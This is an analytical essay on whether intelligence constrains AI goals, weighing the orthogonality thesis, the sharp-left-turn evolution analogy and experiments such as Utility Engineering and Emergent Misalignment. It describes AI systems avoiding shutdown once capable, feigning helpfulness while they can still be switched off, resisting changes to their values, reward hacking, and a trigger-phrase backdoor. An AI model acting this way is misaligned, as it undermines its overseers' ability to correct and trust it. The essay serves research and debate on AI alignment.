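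Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but thinks it would rarely change them. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its original goal.

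There are exceptions, in which a machine has reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine tells a paperclip maker to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the other machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the other machine will make 100 million billion paperclips and look after them. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will produce more paperclips.

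Humans change their goals far more readily than this. Häggström suggests that we do so because we are confused about what our final goals are, if we have any. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung suggests instead that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise by thinking about them. A hunger striker, for instance, can refuse to eat but still feels hungry.

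A simpler explanation is that people have many goals at once and can use one to judge another. A smoker may decide to quit, for example, because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. A machine with several conflicting goals might revise them in the same way, but a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no other goal against which to judge that one. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many goals a machine has, and we can't learn that from surveys of humans.

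Evidence that smarter people revise their final goals more often, and usually for the better, would support Müller and Cannon, but the studies of intelligence and values don't measure this. Stanovich's argument counts slightly against Müller and Cannon, because it suggests that a person can reason very well and still rarely question her aims.

### Are there moral truths for a machine to discover?

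Other critics start from *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligence tends to give an agent more true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, it should give the agent more true moral beliefs. The post adds that believing something is wrong is a good reason not to aim at it, and concludes that a superintelligent agent would very probably be moral.

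The post argues against the researcher Stuart Armstrong's stronger version of the thesis, that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little. Its argument doesn't count against the possibility claim, since something very improbable can still exist.

Häggström points out that moral realism would protect us only if there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels it to act on them. He is sceptical that all three are true, but thinks nobody can rule it out. Even if they are, humans might not be safe. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

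Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, roughly the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily motivates you to do it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

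He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but have no interest in following it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, because he uses words like "wrong" without the motivation that belongs to them. They would say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but this wouldn't make the machine any less intelligent or dangerous.

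Scientists' opposition to the Nazis is weak evidence for a link between intelligence and moral insight. Dung describes an argument for this link from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that few great scientists supported the Nazis and that many left Germany and spoke out. But the Nazis had driven many of these scientists, including Albert Einstein, out of their country or their jobs because they were Jewish, which gave them reason to oppose the government even without unusual insight.

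Human data would support the moral realists more strongly if smarter people from very different backgrounds tended to reach the same moral views, especially views that went against their own interests. The evidence is mixed. Smarter people lean towards social liberalism, but on economic questions, Swedish twins with higher genetic scores for ability seemed to favour whatever suited their own class. That doesn't look like the discovery of a shared truth. A realist could reply that no human is intelligent enough to have discovered much of the moral truth.

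Even real agreement among smart people would be hard to interpret, because people have similar drives and many of them read the same books. The agreement might reflect a moral truth or just what suits humans.

### When beliefs and values change together

The orthogonality thesis assumes that you can divide a mind into intelligence, which may improve, and final goals, which may stay the same. The *obliqueness thesis* holds that the two can't be separated so neatly, because some of what an agent values tends to change as it learns more and reasons better. On this view, intelligence still doesn't lead every agent to the same goals.

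People describe what they want using their picture of the world, and that picture can turn out to be wrong. Suppose a man wants above all to please the spirits of his ancestors, but then stops believing in spirits. He might honour his ancestors' memory, look after his living relatives, or give up the whole idea. His old goal doesn't determine which of these he should do. A superintelligence might face the same problem if it found that some concept in its goal didn't match anything in the world.

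Another reason is that it is hard to tell an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. Suppose Rosa and Sam both leave home without an umbrella. Rosa thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and counts getting wet as a loss of 10 units, so her expected loss is 2 units. Sam thinks the chance is 40% but counts getting wet as a loss of only 5 units, so his expected loss is also 2. You can often explain the same behaviour by attributing different beliefs to an agent and adjusting its values to match. If you can't separate its beliefs from its values, it is hard to claim that only the beliefs depend on intelligence.

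This is a good objection to a strong version of the thesis, which says that combining high intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. It applies less clearly to Bostrom's own version, because values that usually change with intelligence might not have to. Beliefs and values also seem easier to separate in some cases than in others. When a smoker learns that cigarettes cause cancer, her beliefs have changed, and we don't usually need to ask whether her values have changed too.

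The human findings fit the obliqueness thesis fairly well, because smarter people have somewhat different values and researchers often can't tell whether a changed opinion reflects a new belief or a new value. But the findings fit the opposing view just as well, since better knowledge can change people's opinions while their final goals stay fixed. Human data would count against the obliqueness thesis if studies measured final goals well and found that they didn't change as people learned more.

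Häggström also considers a middle position, in which a superintelligence that revised its goals would eventually settle on one of a limited number of stable ones, depending on where it started. Designers then couldn't freely choose its final goal, but they could try to start it near a good one. Human averages wouldn't show how many stable goals there are. A better test would follow individual people for decades and see whether the goals of those who reflect a great deal end up in a few distinct groups.

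### Does intelligence need values in order to work?

Heylighen (2026), the most recent of these critics, thinks that intelligence can't work without values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped organisms stay alive. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a warning that a berry may be poisonous. He concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

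He thinks values solve a problem for any intelligent agent, because it can't consider everything it might do. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and 60 turns in a game, there are 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 followed by 88 zeros, which is more than any computer could check. Real life has far more possibilities, and an agent uses its values to choose which ones to consider. For example, a hungry animal looks for food and ignores most pebbles.

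Heylighen says language models learn their values, along with their knowledge, from human writing. He argues that a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

He is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but this doesn't show that it needs human values. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could learn to pay attention to steel prices and ignore poetry. Language models do pick up human values from text, but that text also describes fraud, blackmail and war, and developers then train the models in other ways.

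Heylighen also rejects the argument that, because power and survival help with almost any goal, a machine would seek them whatever its final goal. He says no agent could list every possible obstacle to its plans, let alone remove them all. But an agent doesn't need a complete list to notice an obvious obstacle, such as a person about to switch it off.

Correlations between people's IQs and their values hardly bear on his argument, because he is describing something that all humans share. People feel pain and hunger however clever they are, so his theory could be true even if intelligence had no correlation with any value. Evidence about people whose sense of what matters had changed would be more useful. For example, if patients whose emotions became blunted after a brain injury could no longer plan their lives, that would suggest that human intelligence depends on values, though it wouldn't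 show which values a machine needs.

Heylighen's theory also undermines the argument from humans. He thinks today's AI systems have no drive to survive, dominate or compete, because natural selection didn't shape them. If he is right, intelligence and values go together in both humans and language models, but the values come from different sources. You couldn't use smarter people's attitudes to their own safety to predict how a machine would respond to being switched off.

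Dung describes a narrower link between intelligence and values, proposed by the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally depend on each other, and he points to cognitive problems in psychopaths. If he is right, an AI that became highly intelligent would usually develop moral abilities as well. Human data are more relevant to this proposal, but they give it little support, since studies have found almost no link between intelligence and psychopathic traits. Most people in these studies aren't clinical psychopaths, though, so a link could still exist in extreme cases.

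Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as wanting to be moral. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers and still care only about paperclips. He also argues that *reinforcement learning* gives a reason to think intelligence and goals are separable in AI. In this method, developers choose a reward, such as points in a video game, and the system learns to earn as much of it as it can. Developers can train systems to be very good at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly.

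If the reward determines such a system's goal, that goal depends on the developers' choice, not on how intelligent the system becomes. Dung says that intelligence and final goals might therefore be independent in AI but not in humans. This answers the question of why humans would be different. A clear effect of intelligence on human goals therefore wouldn't refute his argument, and the lack of one would give it little support.

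He acknowledges that his argument may not apply to systems that learn in other ways, because it is harder to say what their final goals are. He also acknowledges that skill at a video game is much narrower than the ability to do complex tasks in the real world. Perhaps only some rewards can produce that broad ability, in which case intelligence would restrict a machine's goals.

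## Does the human departure from reproduction predict what capable AI will want?

The human departure from reproduction shows that a mind can end up with different goals from the ones its training favoured, but it is poor evidence about how far a capable AI's goals will stray.

This argument compares natural selection with AI training, so it is about humans as a species rather than differences between people. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, but once people understood how reproduction works, they invented increasingly effective ways to prevent it. If AI training is similar, a capable AI may pursue something other than what its developers trained it to do.

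### From red doors to contraception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what a process shapes a system to do and what the system itself pursues. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue anything. A program that searches possible plans for the highest-scoring one does pursue a high score.

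Training can produce a system of the second kind. Developers check how well the system performs, and the training process adjusts it until it does well. If the resulting system makes plans, its goal is whatever happened to produce good performance during training, not one that someone wrote in directly.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An AI that aims for doors and an AI that aims for red things will both score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the first will go to a door, while the second will still navigate well but go to a red object instead.

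Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from biology. Natural selection corresponds to the training process, and the human brain corresponds to the system that makes plans. People pursue their own desires rather than fitness, so some decide not to have children. The researchers say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny". They offer it mainly as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

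*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) relies on the analogy much more heavily. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some AI to eventually become very good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this change the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good behaviour won't carry over to the new situation.

His reason is that accurate thinking helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same skills. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers had in mind. A capable system also has reasons to get round restrictions. In his example, an imaginary company trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and concludes that it will always accept being switched off. When the AI becomes much more capable, it sees that being switched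 off would interfere with its plans and starts trying to avoid it.

Soares thinks human history followed the same pattern. Our ape ancestors couldn't have understood how eating and having sex spread their genes. Humans can, but they still do both because they enjoy them, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), using food as another example. Soares explains on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, but then they invented Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small gap between what people enjoyed and what was good for them into a large one. In his review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson cites the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener that people enjoy although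 it gives them practically no energy. That preference would have been very hard to predict from the way selection works.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers, even though developers might seem to have more control than natural selection did. Developers keep adjusting a system until it behaves as they want, without knowing what inside it produces the behaviour.

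Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards behaviour and doesn't choose a system's goals directly.
2. Several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
3. A system may therefore acquire a goal that only overlaps with the intended one.
4. As the system becomes more capable, it finds new options, and the two goals recommend different actions.
5. Becoming more intelligent gives it no reason to swap its own goal for the intended one.

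The maze example shows that the first four steps are possible. Humans are the main evidence for the fifth, because they can now understand what selection favoured and still don't adopt it as their goal. But one species can't show how often this happens or how serious the mismatch usually is.

### Did evolution train us in the way developers train AI?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution and AI training are too different for the comparison to be useful. Selection shaped each person's values only indirectly, through genes that build a brain that can learn and that finds some experiences rewarding. People then acquire most of their values during their lives, through a learning process that doesn't track how many copies of their genes they pass on.

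The brain also does far more learning than selection does. Quintin Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation. In that time, selection makes one small change to the population's genes. If a child learns something that will reduce its fitness, selection can't correct it during the child's lifetime.

To repeat this in AI, developers would have to build a learning system whose own rewards were unrelated to human aims, let it learn about a billion times more than the process supervising it, and never intervene. Pope compares this to a car company whose cars explode because it fitted them with landmines instead of hubcaps. Other car makers can learn only that they shouldn't use landmines.

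Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in one environment and then released into another. A girl born to foragers 50,000 years ago and a girl born in London today have similar brains, but each learns from the world around her. He compares them to two AI systems with the same design but different training data, so it is unsurprising that they want different things.

This is a good objection to comparing ancient people with modern ones, but people's behaviour can also change within a lifetime. Many women who were already 30 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960 started taking it. It changed how many children they had, even though they had learned most of their values by then.

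Pope separately attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture, which lets humans pass on some of what they learn, while other animals lose nearly all of it when they die. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so he sees no reason to expect a similar leap when they improve their methods.

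He does think AI could advance quickly in other ways, for instance by doing AI research or by finding its own training data. Finding its own data worries him more, because an AI that repeatedly chose what to learn from could drift away from human values. But he expects today's methods of making AI behave well to mostly keep working. He lists eight of these methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts, without having tested it, that none of the advances would ruin any of the methods.

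*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in saying that forecasts about AI shouldn't refer to evolution at all. Understanding one event in human history doesn't make the rest irrelevant. If people could learn only from cases with exactly the same mechanism, they would have to give up most historical comparisons.

Pope's argument weakens the case for expecting an extreme mismatch, because AI training acts directly on the system that makes the decisions. A smaller mismatch is still possible. The AI in the maze could learn to seek red things even though its developers trained it directly and rewarded exactly what they wanted. In practice, developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, such as the approval of people who rate an AI's answers. An AI could then learn to impress the raters instead of helping them.

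*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests that animal breeding may be a closer comparison. (Gradient descent is the standard method of training AI, which makes many small adjustments that each improve performance.) A breeder decides which trait she wants and keeps choosing animals that have it. She has much more control than natural selection allows, but she still chooses animals by what she can observe. For example, a farmer who breeds dogs to be gentle with his children might get dogs that are gentle only when he is watching.

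### Have people really abandoned what selection favoured?

The post *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* argues that people haven't strayed very far from what evolution selected for. On this view, selection never trained humans for fitness as such, but favoured different traits at different times. When soot blackened English cities, for example, dark moths survived better than light ones because they were harder for birds to see. When the air became cleaner, light moths did better again. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and isn't itself a trait that selection can favour.

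Selection favoured the human desires to have sex, have children and look after them, and most people still have all three. The post cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Even computer games appeal to old desires, such as those for company, stories and a feeling of competence.

People also limited family size long before modern contraception. The post draws on an anthropology book that describes foraging societies in which parents abandoned or killed some newborns because they couldn't feed or carry them. Among the Tapirapé of central Brazil, custom allowed three children per family. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could work, tended to have larger families. People have therefore long weighed children against other things they care about, and contraception gave them a far less terrible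 way to limit family size.

If this is right, the analogy might even be reassuring. Selection gave humans many competing desires, so it isn't surprising that some people put other desires ahead of having children. If developers consistently trained an AI to care about human welfare and nothing else, they might get a system that still cared about it as it became more capable.

The commenter leogao replies that the argument from evolution predicts lasting desires. People want much the same things as their ancestors did, but in a world with contraception those desires lead to fewer children. An AI could likewise behave differently in new circumstances without any change in its goals. For example, an AI that cares only about making small metal shapes might help people because they would switch it off if it didn't. Once they can no longer switch it off, it has no reason to keep helping them.

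The post's author agrees that an AI's behaviour may move away from what its developers wanted when its circumstances change, but he denies that human history shows it will change beyond recognition. The human record supports him on this point. Most people still want children, and birth rates have been falling for only a few generations, too short a time to show where the decline will end.

Natural selection has had little time to respond to modern contraception, but the desire for children could become more common if people who strongly want them have more and pass that desire on. Developers can respond much faster, by retraining an AI as soon as they notice a problem. The human case therefore looks too pessimistic as a guide to AI, as long as developers do notice problems and the AI can't stop them from retraining it.

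*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and calls humans a triumph for evolution. It estimates that our species is more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of its genes. If intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we might also expect to find ruins left by other intelligent species that died out, but we haven't found any.

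Critics in the comments reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species suffers, rather than genes that are simply numerous. By that standard, people who could afford six children and choose to have one are doing badly, however many humans there are. The disagreement is hard to settle because selection has no intentions we could use to decide which measure is right. Developers do have intentions, and if they wanted an AI to cure diseases and it made a billion copies of itself instead, they wouldn't call it a success.

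Much of the human population boom also happened before reliable contraception was widely available, so it shows the effect of evolved desires when satisfying them still tended to produce children. Soares's argument is about what happens once a mind can satisfy those desires in other ways.

The appropriate level of worry may therefore depend on how closely people supervise AI. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes the disagreement partly to the two sides' different assumptions about the amount of supervision. Its author ends up "mostly pessimistic" but suggests some approaches that might work.

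### Do smarter people depart further?

The evidence that intelligence itself drives people away from reproduction is weak at best. If it did, we would expect the most intelligent people to have the fewest children, but higher intelligence test scores go with slightly fewer children among American women and slightly more among Swedish and Norwegian men.

One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* says that low IQ and little education probably cause women to have more children. This is doubtful, because much of the link among Swedish women seems to come from differences between families. Another commenter concludes that humans turn against evolution's goals as soon as they are able to. That doesn't fit Sweden, where better-paid men have more children although they presumably have more choice than most.

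But the argument from evolution can hold even if smarter people don't have fewer children, because people share their inventions. Skilled chemists developed the contraceptive pill, but anyone can take it. If one brilliant woman on an island discovered a herb that prevents pregnancy and told all her neighbours, births could fall by half in every family, clever or not. The islanders' intelligence would have reduced births, yet a survey would find no correlation between a woman's intelligence and her number of children.

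Soares instead expects clever people to be eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their ordinary pleasures with a plan to maximise fitness. Fertility records fit this prediction. Among Swedish men with above-average intelligence scores, the typical number of children stays just below two. If understanding evolution made people adopt fitness as a goal, we would expect at least the cleverest men to have very large families.

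So the differences between people give little evidence that intelligence drives people away from reproduction, but some evidence that it doesn't draw them towards it. The second idea is the one that matters for AI, because it suggests that developers can't rely on a system to adopt the intended goal just because it has become clever enough to understand it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues from human history that intelligence transforms the goals it serves. The urge to explore the next valley turned into a wish to map the early universe, and the desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. The essay treats this as weak evidence that a very intelligent machine wouldn't keep a goal as narrow as making paperclips. It predicts that the machines that outcompete others will value intelligence itself, which would not make them kind to humans.

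Smarter people tend to enjoy intellectual activities more, which fits the essay's account. But an astronomer who maps the early universe may still be pursuing an old goal in a new way, if she wants her colleagues' admiration as her ancestors wanted their tribe's. Many of the mathematically gifted people whom researchers followed into middle age still named family as the most important part of a meaningful life, so their new interests hadn't replaced the old ones.

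The essay also argues that machines that value intelligence for its own sake would outcompete those that use it only as a means. One commenter doubts this, because ants are very successful without being clever. Many simple programs that copied themselves quickly might likewise outcompete a few brilliant ones.

### Measuring what AI models prefer

Researchers can now study AI models directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that this makes the analogy with evolution unnecessary, because even poor evidence about how trained systems behave in new situations is better.

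In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, and checked whether a single scale of values could explain its choices.

More capable models, as measured by a broad knowledge test, made more consistent choices and had preferences more similar to each other's. This looks like evidence against the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the AI systems people actually build.

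However, the models did not converge on fairer values. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, seemed to value one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. More capable models also tended to object more to future changes in their values. If these preferences are real, greater capability came with some preferences that few developers would have chosen.

The models' preferences may be similar because of shared training rather than capability. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, then train them to be helpful in similar ways. Larger models may absorb more of this shared material, which could make their preferences more alike even if capability had no effect of its own. To test whether capability itself makes preferences converge, researchers would need models that started with very different goals.

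Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference when it has hardly any. Suppose a model has no real view about which of two charities deserves a donation, but the wording leads it to pick the first 60% of the time. The researchers' scale would then rank that charity higher. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question.

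An AI model's stated values, like a person's, may not match its behaviour. A model whose answers favour sacrificing ten people to save one might never act that way on a real task.

### Changing a model's behaviour without making it smarter

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether capability and conduct can change separately. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

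The retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The extra training was tiny compared with the training that gave GPT-4o its abilities, so the two versions probably differed much more in behavior than in intelligence.

In one variation, the model behaved badly only when the question contained a particular trigger phrase. Adding a phrase to a question doesn't change how capable the model is, so the same model could behave well or badly at about the same level of ability. This supports the claim that ability and conduct are separable. It is weaker evidence that ability and final goals are, because the model may have been imitating a villain from its training data rather than pursuing a villain's aims.

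The experiment also shows that developers may not be able to change one part of a model's behavior without changing the rest. Nobody trained the model to talk about enslaving people. In a comparison version, users asked for the same kind of flawed code for a computer security class, and the model didn't develop the wider problem. The wider problem seems to have come from the apparent wish to harm the user rather than from the flawed code itself.

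Pope expects training to make a model more likely to do similar things in similar situations. Betley's results are compatible with that, but they show that a model may treat situations as similar when its developers see no connection between them. The results also give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, since the training had effects that nobody had asked for. But those effects appeared without any leap in capability, so they don't show that a sharp left turn will happen.

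GPT-4o is now an old model, and much more capable ones may respond differently to the same training. To find out whether such progress is dangerous, Pope suggests combining a method that makes models behave well with a technical advance that makes them more capable, then measuring whether the method still works.
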